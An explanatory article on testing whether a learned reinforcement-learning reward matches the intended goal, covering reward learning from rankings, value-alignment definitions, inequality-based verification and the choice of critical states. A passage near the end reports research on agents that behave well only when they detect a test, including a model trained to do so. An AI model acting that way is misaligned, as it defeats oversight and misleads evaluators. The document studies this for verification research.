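# Testing a learned reward function at a few critical states

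## Learned rewards and why they need checking

A verification test for a learned reward function checks whether an AI agent has learned the goal a person had in mind. The person questions the agent about a small number of chosen situations and judges from its answers. Such tests are needed in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent chooses its actions to collect as much as possible of a numerical score, the reward. When nobody can write a suitable score by hand, the agent has to infer one from human behaviour or judgement, and it may infer the wrong one. Inspecting the result in every situation is rarely possible, since a car, for example, can meet a continuous range of situations. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare the test they want to a driving test, with one small set of questions that a person can give to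 any agent.

### States, actions and rewards

One example from Brown and colleagues is an island drawn as a grid. Each cell is a state, meaning a situation the agent can be in. In each state the agent can choose among a few actions, here steps to neighbouring cells, and the environment determines how likely each action is to lead to each next state. The reward function gives every state a number: 50 for the green goal cell, where the walk ends, −1 for a white cell of dry land and −50 for a blue cell of water. The colours are the features, which are the measurable properties used to compute the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights. They regard this as a mild restriction, because a feature can be a complicated function of the state.

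A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. To compare policies, we add up the rewards along the way, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent on a white cell has two routes to the goal. The dry route crosses two more white cells and has a total discounted reward of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 50, or about 33.7. The shortcut crosses one cell of water and has a total of −1 − 0.9 × 50 + 0.81 × 50 = −5.5. These totals are the action values of the two first steps, where an action value is the total discounted reward expected after taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest action value in every state, so here the agent takes the dry route.

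### Learning a reward from ranked trajectories

The reward in the island example is easy to write by hand, but a reward for driving is harder. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes two ways a handwritten reward can go wrong. The designer may leave out something that matters to users, or leave in a quirk that lets an agent score highly by harmful means. Reward learning instead infers the reward from data. One common kind of data is the ranked pair, which consists of two trajectories (sequences of states), one of which a person has marked as better. Neither trajectory needs to show good performance.

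Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, fit a reward to such pairs with a formula from an earlier method called B-REX. If R(τ) is the plain, undiscounted sum of rewards along trajectory τ, the probability that the person ranks τ₁ above τ₂ is

exp(β·R(τ₁)) / [exp(β·R(τ₁)) + exp(β·R(τ₂))].

The number β expresses how closely the rankings follow the totals. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to prefer either trajectory, and as β grows the person almost always prefers the one with the higher total. On the island the dry route totals 47 and the shortcut −1, so with β = 0.05 the person prefers the dry route with probability 0.92. Learning uses these probabilities to infer the reward function from the rankings. For each candidate reward function, the learning algorithm multiplies the probabilities of all the rankings in the dataset and weights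 the product by how plausible the candidate was beforehand. It then gives the agent the most probable candidate. When the reward is a neural network, training adjusts the network to make the recorded rankings as probable as it can.

The formula scores a candidate only on the trajectories in the dataset. Two reward functions with the same totals there fit equally well, however much they differ elsewhere. Mahmud and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car. In its data the driver always stops when a person crosses the street with dogs, and no dog ever appears without a person. Four reward functions fit these data equally well, each with the same penalty for failing to stop in the recorded case:

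| Candidate | It rewards stopping for | Person with dogs (in the data) | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | pedestrians; dogs play no part | stops | drives on | drives on |
| R2 | pedestrians accompanied by dogs | stops | drives on | drives on |
| R3 (intended) | pedestrians or dogs | stops | stops | drives on |
| R4 | any object, leaves included | stops | stops | stops |

Nothing in the data favours R3. A car that learns R1 or R2 would drive flawlessly in training but might hit a stray dog. A question about a lone dog would rule out R1 and R2, but not R4. A second question, about a plastic bag or a leaf, would rule out R4 and leave only the intended reward, which even a large amount of ordinary driving data could not identify.

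Collecting more of the same data does not help much. Mahmud and colleagues varied the dataset from 2 to 2,048 trajectories and measured how well the learned reward predicted rankings in new environments. Accuracy stopped improving at 128 trajectories for weighted-sum rewards and at 1,024 for neural networks, because further trajectories from the same source contained nothing about the new situations. More varied data would do better, but the same researchers point out in *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024) that some situations are impractical or dangerous to demonstrate. The fault also occurs outside driving. Reward models for language models also learn from ranked pairs, and according to *R-Align* (2026) they may still give too much weight to an answer's length or formatting.

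Whether unlimited data would determine the reward depends on what people compare. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain possible after infinitely many comparisons of various kinds. If people compare every possible fragment of behaviour, of any length, and make errors exactly as a formula like the one above predicts, the data determine the reward of every move that can occur. The errors are informative because a pair that people often get wrong must have totals close together. More rewards remain possible if people make no errors, since their comparisons then reveal only the order of the totals, or if they compare only whole trajectories from the usual starting points.

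*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that learned rewards can fail in a way that one can reproduce on the island. Adding 10 to every cell's reward raises the totals of equally long trajectories by the same amount, so the probability of every ranking of them stays the same. But a white cell now gives a reward of 9 per step. An agent that wanders on dry land forever collects 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90, while one that steps onto the goal from an adjacent cell collects 9 + 0.9 × 60 = 63, so the best policy is now never to reach the goal.

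### When a different reward is still aligned

Comparing the learned numbers with the intended ones, even when both are available, does not settle the question, because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward on the island also doubles every action value, so the best action in each cell stays the best. Brown and colleagues note that rescaling can make the difference between two rewards look arbitrarily large without changing the optimal policy. A smaller difference can also do more harm than a larger one. Doubling changes the goal's reward by 50 and is harmless, while the addition of 10 changes that number by less and ruins the agent. Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity in a learned reward a problem only if the rewards that fit the data lead to different outcomes in the intended application. They add that where the deployed agent reaches states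 very different from those in training, the data give no guarantee, and the reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in biases.

Brown and colleagues therefore define alignment through behaviour. Let V*(s) be the best total discounted reward that any policy can achieve from state s under the intended reward, and V^π(s) what the agent's policy π achieves from there under that same reward. The policy is ε-value aligned if

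V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

This means that, wherever the agent starts, its policy falls short of the best achievable value by at most ε. With ε = 0 the alignment is exact. On the island, an agent whose dry route is one cell longer than necessary loses about 4.4 from the starting cell above, and one that takes the shortcut loses about 39. With ε = 5, the agent on the dry route is acceptable if it does no worse from other starting cells, but the one that takes the shortcut is not.

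The definition covers every state, so a single bad state is enough to make an agent misaligned, even if the agent rarely reaches it. Alignment also depends on the environment. In a town where people and dogs only ever cross the road together, a car with reward R2 could be exactly aligned, but it would become misaligned the first time a dog crossed alone. The tester therefore has to decide whether to include states with a lone dog.

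A test can produce a false pass, in which a misaligned agent passes, or a false fail, in which an aligned agent fails. The technical papers call these false positives and false negatives. Brown and colleagues treat test design as an optimisation problem. They seek the smallest set of questions for which any agent outside the ε limit has at most a chosen probability of passing, and any agent within it has at most a second chosen probability of failing. Both probabilities must be limited, because a test that failed every agent would never produce a false pass. For safety, a false pass is the worse error because it lets a misaligned agent be deployed, while a false fail causes a delay and some needless repair.

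### Three meanings of "critical state"

A test with only a few questions should ask about the states where the answers matter. Researchers call these critical states, but they use the term in three senses, which differ in whose values determine which states are critical.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if the agent's own action values rate the best action there much higher than the average one. On an empty highway, it makes little difference whether a car speeds up or slows down slightly, but when the vehicle in front brakes hard, nearly every action except braking is bad. The agent shows a person how it acts in its critical states, and the person can spot three kinds of fault: a state that should not be on the list, such as an empty crosswalk where the car treats stopping as vital; a state that is missing,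 such as a red light; or a state that belongs there but in which the agent does the wrong thing. (Huang and colleagues call the first two "false positives" and "false negatives", but these terms do not refer to passing or failing a test.) The method shows what the agent has learned to treat as important, but it is weak at revealing missing states because the person has to notice them unaided. For example, a car with reward R2 attaches no importance to stopping for a lone dog, so that scene may not appear among its critical states.

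Brown and colleagues instead define critical states by the tester's action values. They compute where the choice of action matters most under the intended reward, then check what the agent would do there. A lone dog now counts as critical, provided that it is among the states considered. The test shows whether the agent acts correctly in the states that matter most to the tester, but not why. Brown and colleagues also considered comparing the agent's own critical states with the tester's, but rejected the idea because of the scaling problem. Doubling an agent's rewards doubles every gap between its action values, so more states exceed any fixed threshold even though the agent's behaviour is unchanged. Their version requires the tester to have the intended reward in a form that can be used in calculations.

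Mahmud and colleagues let the tester judge which states are critical, without such a calculation, using a broader knowledge of the task than the dataset contains. The workshop version, *REVEALE* (2023), refers only to critical states that the human identifies. The agent then explains its reward at that state instead of naming an action. This can expose a fault that the other two methods miss when they look only at recorded scenes. All four candidate rewards make the car stop for a person with dogs, but if the explanation gives the dogs little weight of their own, the car may not stop for a dog alone. The tester does not have to think of the lone dog beforehand, but does have to recognise a bad reason in the explanation. The choice of states also depends entirely on the tester's judgement, and Mahmud and colleagues leave automatic selection to future work.

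The tester follows the same steps whichever sense is in use. The first is to establish which questions the agent can answer. An engineer with access to the internals may be able to read the reward weights directly, but with a sealed policy only the actions can be observed. The tester then chooses the states, asks the questions, and judges the answers. This judgment is a calculation if the intended reward is written down, and a matter of opinion if it exists only in the tester's head. Finally, the tester decides whether the result supports a claim about the tested states alone, about every state of this environment, or about environments the agent has yet to enter.

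## How many questions a check needs

The most thorough check asks the agent for its action in every state and compares each answer with the best action under the intended reward. This requires 10,000 questions for an island of 100 by 100 cells and infinitely many for a self-driving car. If the agent reports the full probabilities with which it chooses its actions, one question per state is enough to determine whether it is aligned, which it is if every action with a probability above zero is a best action. But Brown and colleagues prove that if the tester sees only sampled actions, even asking in every state is not enough to certify the agent.

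Their Proposition 1 concerns a sealed agent that may act at random. The tester asks n times what the agent does in some state and sees one sampled action each time. If the agent picks a best action there with probability p, all n answers are good with probability pⁿ. The proof uses an agent that chooses uniformly among all actions. On the island, where one of the four actions is best, such an agent gives ten good answers about one cell about once in a million attempts. No finite number of questions brings this probability to zero.

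Smaller faults are much harder to catch. An agent that steps into the water one time in a hundred, at a single cell, passes 100 questions about that cell with probability 0.37 and 300 questions with probability 0.05. Asking 300 questions about each of 10,000 cells takes three million questions, and an agent that errs at only one cell, one time in 10,000, would still pass with probability 0.97.

The tester in this proof has no reason to expect the agent's answers to be related, whether in different states or in the same state at different times. Brown and colleagues add two assumptions that relate them. The first is that the agent is rational, meaning it only takes actions with the highest action value under its own reward function. The second is that this reward function is a weighted sum of features that the tester also knows.

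### Recovering the weights from a few states

Let the agent's reward be R′(s) = w′·φ(s), with k features, so w′ has k unknown weights. When the agent reports its reward at one state, the tester gets one linear equation in these weights. The tester needs k linearly independent equations to find them all.

The features of the states determine how many such equations exist. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows list the features of each state. Its rank is the largest number of rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others, and is at most k. So rank(Φ) well-chosen states are enough. If the rank is smaller than k, some feature is a weighted sum of other features in every state, and the tester can drop it without changing the verdict on any policy. If the answers are noisy, the tester asks more questions and estimates the weights by linear regression.

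Every cell of the island has exactly one colour, so the tester asks for the reward of one green cell, one white cell and one blue cell, and the three answers are the weights. Enlarging the island to 10,000 cells only adds rows to Φ that repeat existing ones, so three questions still suffice. Features can also overlap. If some white cells were windy, an answer of −1 for a calm white cell and −4 for a windy one would give wind a weight of −3.

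### From weights to a verdict

The recovered weights can differ from the intended ones and still be acceptable, since doubling them all doesn't change which policy is best. The tester could compute the agent's best policy from its weights and evaluate it under the intended reward, but would have to repeat this heavy computation for every agent. Brown and colleagues instead derive a list of inequalities from the intended reward once, and the tester can then check any agent's weights against that list.

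The derivation counts features instead of adding up rewards. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the tester's best policy. Let μ(s,a) list the expected amount of each feature it meets, where an amount t steps ahead counts γ^t times, as rewards do. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of this course under any weights w is w·μ(s,a). Now take a state s, an action a that is best under the intended reward, and an action b that is not. The inequality for this pair is

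w′·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) > 0.

Each inequality requires the agent's weights, like the tester's, to favour a over b if the agent then follows the tester's best policy. It divides the space of possible weights with a flat boundary and keeps one side. The region that satisfies every inequality is the aligned reward polytope.

On the island, let G, W and B be the agent's weights for green, white and blue. The dry route from the starting cell used earlier has a white count of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and a green count of 0.729. The shortcut has a white count of 1, a blue count of 0.9 and a green count of 0.81. Subtracting gives the inequality for the detour in the table below. One of the other two rows comes from a cell next to the goal, where the agent could waste a step by walking into the edge of the grid. The other comes from a cell separated from the goal by a single white or blue cell. The last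 two columns give the left-hand side, which must be positive.

| Better and worse choice | Inequality | Intended weights: 50, −1, −50 | Agent's answers: 40, −1, +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish now, or waste a step | 0.09G − 0.9W > 0 | 5.40 | 4.50 |
| Dry detour, or wet shortcut | −0.081G + 1.71W − 0.9B > 0 | 39.24 | −9.45 |
| Dry or wet route of equal length | 0.9W − 0.9B > 0 | 44.10 | −5.40 |

Suppose an agent on the 10,000-cell island answers 40, −1 and +5. The 40 is acceptable, because the agent would satisfy all three inequalities if its blue weight were −50 instead of +5. The +5 breaks the detour inequality, so the agent fails after three questions. It would take the shortcut and then stay in the water, because wading forever collects 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, while stepping from the water onto the goal collects 5 + 0.9 × 40 = 41.

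The same list also detects the agent whose rewards are all 10 too high, which never walks to the goal. Its weights are 60, 9 and −40, and they violate the finishing inequality, whose left-hand side is 0.09 × 60 − 0.9 × 9 = −2.7. Doubling the intended weights doubles every left-hand side, so every inequality still holds.

### Removing redundant inequalities

With one best action and three worse ones in each cell, the large island produces nearly 30,000 inequalities, but most are redundant. For example, if an agent next to the goal steps away and comes back, it wastes two steps instead of one. The resulting inequality, 0.171G − 1.71W > 0, is the finishing inequality multiplied by 1.9. Brown and colleagues detect such duplicates by comparing the directions of the coefficient lists.

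Other inequalities are redundant only because several of the rest together imply them. To find these, Brown and colleagues use a procedure from *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018). It uses linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The procedure removes one inequality from the list and finds the smallest possible value of its left-hand side while the remaining inequalities hold. If this value is zero or more, the others already enforce the inequality, and it is deleted. Otherwise it goes back on the list. The procedure needs to test each inequality only once.

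In the table, the inequality for routes of equal length is redundant, because adding 0.9 times the finishing inequality to the detour inequality gives exactly 0.9W − 0.9B > 0. The other two are needed.

A six-cell grid in Brown and Niekum's work shows how unevenly the states contribute. Five cells are white and one is grey, and the best policy avoids the grey cell. One demonstration of this policy is consistent with grey being no worse than white. Another starts in the top right corner, where the agent must cross the grey cell or go around it, and yields all the constraints that the complete policy yields.

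### Why satisfying the inequalities is enough

Brown and colleagues state in Lemma 1 that an agent whose weights satisfy every inequality is exactly aligned. To prove this, suppose the agent follows the tester's best policy. The inequalities mean that switching to a worse action in any state would lower the agent's total reward, measured by its own weights. By the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, a policy is optimal if no change of action in a single state can improve it. So the tester's best policy is also optimal for the agent.

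The action values in the inequalities are therefore the agent's true optimal action values. So every action the tester considers worse is also strictly worse for the agent, and a rational agent never takes it. This means all of the agent's optimal policies are optimal under the intended reward.

The first step needs a condition that the lemma does not state. If the tester rates two actions as equally good, no inequality compares them, and the agent may rate them very differently. Suppose an agent can either take prize X or enter a room and choose between prizes Y and Z. The tester values X at 10 and the other two at 1 each. The agent values X at 60, Y at 100 and Z at 0. If the tester's policy chooses between Y and Z at random, the room is worth 50 to the agent on average. This is less than X, so the only inequality holds. But the agent would choose Y, so it enters the room, which the tester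 considers a mistake. The lemma holds if every state has a single best action, or if tied actions lead to the same feature counts, as two dry routes of equal length do on the island. In these cases, an exactly aligned agent also always satisfies the inequalities.

The strict sign (> rather than ≥) excludes indifferent agents. Brown and Niekum use an older result by Ng and Russell, which uses ≥ and describes all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. This set always contains the all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. In the six-cell grid it also contains rewards that give white cells a weight of zero, and an agent with such a reward loses nothing by wandering on white cells forever. Brown and Niekum excluded only rewards that are the same in every state, while the strict inequalities also exclude the other borderline cases.

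### The count for each kind of question

Theorem 1 applies this result to four kinds of question. It assumes a rational agent and shared features throughout.

| What the agent reports | Questions needed | On the island |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | 1 | 1 |
| The reward of a state | rank(Φ), at most k | 3 |
| The values of states and actions | at most rank(Φ) × (d + 1) | 6 |
| Which of two trajectories it prefers | depends on the environment | 2 on the original grid |

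Value questions are useful when an agent stores action values but no separate reward function. The reward of a state equals the value of an action there minus γ times the expected value of the next state. If an action can lead to at most d different next states, the tester needs one answer for the action and up to d for the next states. Each move on the island has only one possible outcome, so d = 1. For an aligned agent next to the goal, stepping onto the goal has a value of 44 and the goal itself has a value of 50, so the reward of the agent's current state is 44 − 0.9 × 50 = −1, the reward of a white cell.

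The answer to a preference question shows only which of two total rewards is larger, so it gives one inequality. Removing redundant inequalities therefore reduces the number of questions, whereas with reward questions it only reduces the arithmetic. For the original island grid, Brown and colleagues found that two questions are enough to verify any agent that meets the assumptions. One compares ending at the goal with visiting more white cells, and the other compares white cells with water. A similar grid with lava instead of water also required two questions.

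Larger maps may need more questions. A map with detours of many lengths can produce many inequalities, none of them redundant, even though it still has only three weights. For the general case, Brown and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that random comparisons shrink the region of possible weights exponentially fast. The number of comparisons needed for a close approximation therefore grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. The guarantee is exact only if the chosen comparisons confine the weights to the aligned reward polytope. Comparisons can also be too strict, since an agent may rank two bad routes in the wrong order and still always take the best one.

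Brown and colleagues also ran the tests on simulated agents in random grids of various sizes, with 50 misaligned agents whose rewards were drawn at random. No misaligned agent passed the test based on weights or the test based on preferences. The agents were rational and used the tester's features, so the result confirms the mathematics but is no evidence about agents that violate those assumptions. When the agent reports only its actions, Theorem 1 does not apply, and the tester has to choose states by rules of thumb that allow some false passes.

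### What the saving costs

The check saves questions only if k is small. On a finite grid, any reward function is a weighted sum of features if each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The rank of Φ is then 10,000 on the large island, and the tester needs 10,000 reward questions, as many as in the full check. Linearity therefore restricts the reward function only because the tester and the agent share a short list of features.

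Suppose the agent's reward matches the intended one except at a single white cell, where it is +100. The tester's list has no feature for this cell. Unless the tester asks about it, the answers are 50, −1 and −50, and the agent passes. When deployed, the agent may go to that cell and stay there. If the island has 5,000 white cells and the tester picks one at random, the chance of finding the fault is 1 in 5,000.

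Statistical sampling can replace a list of features, but it takes many more questions and guarantees less. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, describe the intended task by a large population of requirements, such as stopping fully at a stop sign. Each requirement has its own scoring method, source of test cases and threshold. They measure how far an agent exceeds the thresholds, square the excess, and estimate how much larger the average is over the whole population than over the requirements used in training. With their simplest method, an estimate accurate to 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 3,506 newly drawn requirements and about 70,000 test cases. Halving the error quadruples the number of requirements. Their result requires no assumption about the agent's internal structure. But it concerns an average, so good results on most requirements can hide a serious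 failure on a rare one, whereas the inequalities of Brown and colleagues cover every state.

No method can have both advantages in general. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. It also cites a result that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. It adds that restricted systems may still be easy to verify. An agent with three known features is one such system, so the practical question is how many real agents resemble it.

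#### Shared features

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than 100 papers on how robots represent their tasks. It concludes that it is unreasonable to expect a robot's representation to match a person's without special effort, and unrealistic to list in advance every feature that may matter to the person. Anca Dragan co-wrote both this review and *Value Alignment Verification*, so the criticism comes from within the same research group.

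Bobu and colleagues measure the match by how well a linear formula can compute the person's features from the robot's. A verification test also requires that the agent's reward be expressible in the tester's features. A robot may have all of the person's features and several more, and its reward may depend on the extra ones, as it does for the agent with the special white cell. Their measure penalizes the number of features, which discourages extra features but doesn't rule them out.

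#### A linear reward

Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the reward is linear in shared features, and they defend it with three arguments. First, a neural network can learn the features, with only its last layer computing a weighted sum. Second, newer methods let a robot detect when its features cannot explain a person's input and ask about the missing feature. Third, the test may still be a useful approximation when the assumption holds imperfectly, because a tester who asks only about actions or preferences needs a roughly linear reward of their own but doesn't need access to the agent's features.

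The argument about neural networks is correct, but the features in the last layer are specific to one network, and k is then the width of that layer. To test another agent, the tester would have to obtain that agent's features before solving the equations. Under the argument about approximation, the guarantee no longer applies, because it holds only when the agent's reward can be expressed exactly in terms of the shared features.

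The self-driving car from the earlier example shows how a wrong list of features misleads the tester. Candidate R2 rewards stopping only for pedestrians accompanied by dogs. Suppose the tester's two features are "a person is present" and "a dog is present", and the car reports a reward for stopping of 0 for a person alone and 1 for a person with a dog. The equations then give the person a weight of 0 and the dog a weight of 1. The tester wrongly concludes that the car would stop for a lone dog. If the tester also asked about a lone dog, the car would report 0 instead of the predicted 1, which would show that no weights fit all three answers. A tester who asks only the minimum number of questions would miss this. Adding a feature for "person and dog together" fixes the list, but ten yes-or-no features have 1,023 possible combinations, counting the single features, and each could need its own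 weight.

Research on robots still relies on the assumption. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a linear reward and starts from a given list of candidate features, which may be handmade, learned or extracted from a language model. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) partly supports the second argument of Brown and colleagues. Its robot compares demonstrations of a task. If a feature varies widely among them, the demonstrator has probably not shown how much it matters, so the robot asks for new demonstrations that address it. The robot recovered the reward better this way than by asking at random, but it can only ask about features that it already measures.

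#### A rational agent

Assuming that the agent is rational lets the tester infer from the reported weights what the agent will do. Without the weights, the assumption excludes no policy, as Brown and colleagues point out, because every policy is optimal for an agent whose reward is zero everywhere.

A real agent may have the right reward but plan badly. Imagine an agent on the large island that reports 50, −1 and −50 truthfully but plans only five steps ahead. If it starts fifty cells from the goal, every dry path looks equally good to it, and it may never arrive. Its reward satisfies all the inequalities, but the agent is still misaligned by the definition used here, which concerns the policy. Agents that learn by trial and error can have similar faults in states they rarely visited during training. The tester would have to check the policy separately, and with a sealed agent the problem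 in Proposition 1 applies again.

#### Truthful answers

A reward question also assumes that the reported number is the one that guides the agent's actions. A question about behaviour assumes instead that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if an agent can detect signs of a test and adapt its behaviour to them, no finite set of behavioural tests can separate an aligned agent from one that only complies during tests. An agent may comply only during tests without intending to deceive, because it has come to depend on some detail that happens to occur only in tests.

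This obstacle differs from the one in Proposition 1. Each additional question lowers the probability of a false pass when an agent errs at random, but more questions of the same kind don't help if the agent behaves perfectly whenever it detects a test. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly announced an evaluation. It complied less reliably when the prompt conveyed the same purpose indirectly. He built this model to prove that such agents can exist, so it does not show how common they are. He argues that the tester needs information from inside the agent to overcome the problem. Reading the weights would provide that information, as long as they are the weights the agent acts on.

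### Two questions for infinitely many environments

Theorem 1 concerns a single environment, while Theorem 2 of Brown and colleagues covers every environment with the same states and the same intended reward, even if the actions and their effects differ. The reward need not be linear in any features, and the tester needs only two questions. But the answer to each question is a whole policy for an environment that the tester has built.

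In these artificial environments, the agent can either stay where it is forever or gamble in every state except the best and the worst. The gamble moves it permanently to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise. Its choice shows how it values the current state compared with the two extremes. For a white cell on the island, worth −1, staying and gambling are equally good at α = 0.49, because 0.49 × 50 − 0.51 × 50 = −1.

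The tester sets α slightly below this point in one environment and slightly above it in the other. With a permitted loss of ε = 5 and γ = 0.9, the two values of α are 0.4875 and 0.4925. The gambles are worth −1.25 and −0.75 per step, so an agent with the intended reward stays in the first environment and gambles in the second. If the tested agent does the same, its reward for the cell lies between those two values, on a scale where its rewards for the two extreme states are 50 and −50. The tester chooses α this way for every cell, and the two policies together check all the cells.

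These narrow intervals are enough because small errors in the reward cause only a limited loss. Brown and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state, here 0.25, an agent that optimizes one loses at most ε under the other. The agent may undervalue the best policy by up to 0.25 per step and overvalue its own by as much. Over an endless run, each discounted error adds up to at most 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5, so the total loss is at most 5, which is ε.

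The gamble comes from *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), which uses it to learn an unknown reward. The procedure first finds the best and worst states by comparing states in pairs, then narrows down every other state's reward by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. The number of environments grows logarithmically with the number of states and the precision. With 10,000 states and the precision used above, the procedure needs about 37. A tester who already knows the intended reward only has to confirm that the agent's values fall within known intervals, so two environments suffice.

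The number two hides a large amount of work. On the big island the two policies contain 9,998 choices each, or 19,996 in total, about twice as many answers as the full check that asks for one action per cell. The advantage of the theorem is its reach across environments, and it has limits there too:

- The width of the intervals depends on γ. With γ = 0.99 the permitted difference shrinks from 0.25 to 0.025, so the tester has to decide in advance on the highest discount factor that the result should cover.
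- An acceptable agent can fail. If an agent differs from the intended reward only by valuing white cells at −1.5, it loses at most 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 in any environment with γ = 0.9, which is within the limit. But it prefers the gamble worth −1.25 to staying, and so fails.
- An agent with the same reward in every state can pass by luck, because all actions are equally good to it. Amin and Singh show that no number of experiments can rule out such a reward. The proof of Theorem 2 divides by the difference between the agent's highest and lowest reward, which is zero in this case.

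Building the two environments is the greatest practical difficulty, since the tester must decide where every action leads from every state. This is possible in a simulator, but nobody can make a real car move from any given traffic scene to the best or worst one with a chosen probability. Amin and Singh call such control unrealistic and also study an experimenter who can only add walls to a maze of 10 by 10 cells. Brown and colleagues suggest, but leave to future work, a more modest extension for a tester who knows in advance which environments the agent will face. The tester would compute the inequalities for each environment and require the agent's weights to satisfy them all. If the environments share features and the tester asks about rewards, the test would still need at most k questions, however many environments there are.

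## Choosing the states to test

When an agent reveals only its actions, the tester cannot solve for its reward weights, and the result depends on which states the tester chooses. Brown and colleagues outline how a computer could, in principle, search for the best set of states. The computer works out the best policy for each of many reward functions and keeps the policies that lose more than ε under the intended reward. It runs each of these misaligned policies many times from every state to estimate how often one action there would reveal a fault. Then it tries every single state as a test, every pair, every set of three, and so on, until it finds a set that each misaligned policy has only a small chance of passing.

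There are too many sets for this to be practical. A grid of 10 by 10 cells has 161,700 sets of three states and about 75 million sets of five. The island of 10,000 cells has about 167 billion sets of three.

The search also misses small errors that add up, because it counts an answer as a fault only if that one action lowers the best achievable value by more than ε. Suppose ε = 5, and an agent two steps from the goal keeps walking into the edge of the grid. Each wasted step lowers the best achievable value from 38.6 to 33.7, a loss of 4.9, so no answer counts as a fault. But the agent never reaches the goal, and its total is −10. A limit of ε(1 − γ) per answer, here 0.5, would be safe, since losses of at most 0.5 per step add up to at most 5.

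Testers therefore use rules of thumb. Brown and colleagues study three, each of which requires the best policy only for the intended reward function. The tester asks for the agent's action at every selected state and fails the agent if any answer is not a best action. An exactly aligned agent always passes, but one that is good enough may fail. For example, the agent whose dry route is one cell too long is within the limit of 5, but it fails if the tester asks about the cell where it takes the longer way.

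### The action gap

The cheapest rule selects the states where the choice of action matters most. Huang and colleagues measure this by the action gap, which is the value of the best action minus the average value of all actions. A state is critical if

max Q(s,a) − (1/n) · Σ Q(s,a) > t,

where Q(s,a) is the value of action a in state s, n is the number of actions, and t is a threshold that the tester sets. Brown and colleagues use the same formula with the tester's action values instead of the agent's.

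Suppose four actions in one state have the values 10, 9, 9 and 9. The average is 9.25, so the gap between the best value and the average is 0.75. In a second state, the values are 10, 8, 8 and −50, so the average is −6 and the gap is 16. With t = 5, only the second state is critical. Multiplying all rewards by ten increases the gaps to 7.5 and 160, which makes both states critical. Raising t to 50 restores the original selection. In their experiments, Brown and colleagues limited how large the action values could become by giving every list of weights a length of 1.

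Averaging can also hide a single disastrous action. Huang and colleagues divided the steering range of a simulated car into 200 actions. Suppose that 199 of them are worth 10 and the last one, which steers into a barrier, is worth −50. The average is 9.7, so the gap is only 0.3, less than in the harmless state with values 10, 9, 9 and 9. The gap also depends on how an engineer divides up the actions. Splitting the best action in the state with the gap of 16 into ten equally good variants reduces the gap to 4.9, so the state is no longer critical at t = 5.

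One remedy is to subtract the value of the worst action instead of the average. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that uses this difference to select scenes that summarise an agent's behaviour. The state with the barrier now scores 60 and the harmless one scores 1. But a car can steer off the road almost anywhere, so on many roads nearly every state would get a high score.

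Both measures count how much the agent loses by taking one wrong step and then acting well again. On the island, the loss is 5.4 for a wasted step next to the goal and about 0.03 for one fifty steps away. An agent that wastes every step at that distance never reaches the goal, but a tester who chooses states by the gap would hardly ever ask about them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) reports a related problem in showing people what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In the states with the largest differences in action value, the agent returned to its original path after a single deviation, so the two outcomes looked almost the same, and the paper used a different selection rule.

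*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead measures the reward an agent can expect to lose by taking several consecutive random actions. From this it derives a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can take before the loss is likely to exceed a chosen tolerance. For one agent in the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of decisions with the smallest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses, about nine times the share expected in a random 5%. A tester can therefore learn a lot from a small set of states. Still, more than half of the losses occurred elsewhere, and the researchers could measure them only because the game has a score.

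### Finding critical states automatically

Most work from 2025 and 2026 on finding critical states aims to concentrate training on decisions where the agent can still improve. The states this picks out aren't always the ones a tester needs.

*Critical-State RL* (2026), a paper on agents that use software tools, replaces the plain average in the action gap with the average over the actions of a reference policy. A tester could use a policy with a suspected fault as the reference, such as that of the car with reward R2. This car stops when a person crosses with dogs, so the gap there is zero. It drives on when a dog crosses alone, and the gap is then the full difference in value between stopping and driving on, no matter how many harmless actions the car has. This would solve the problem of averaging, but only for faults the tester has thought of. Nobody appears to have tried it as a test.

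*Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) takes candidate states from successful demonstrations and looks for those where a large share of the actions ends the episode, for example in a crash. Only 0.5% of the actions do so in the state with the barrier, so this method also misses a rare disaster.

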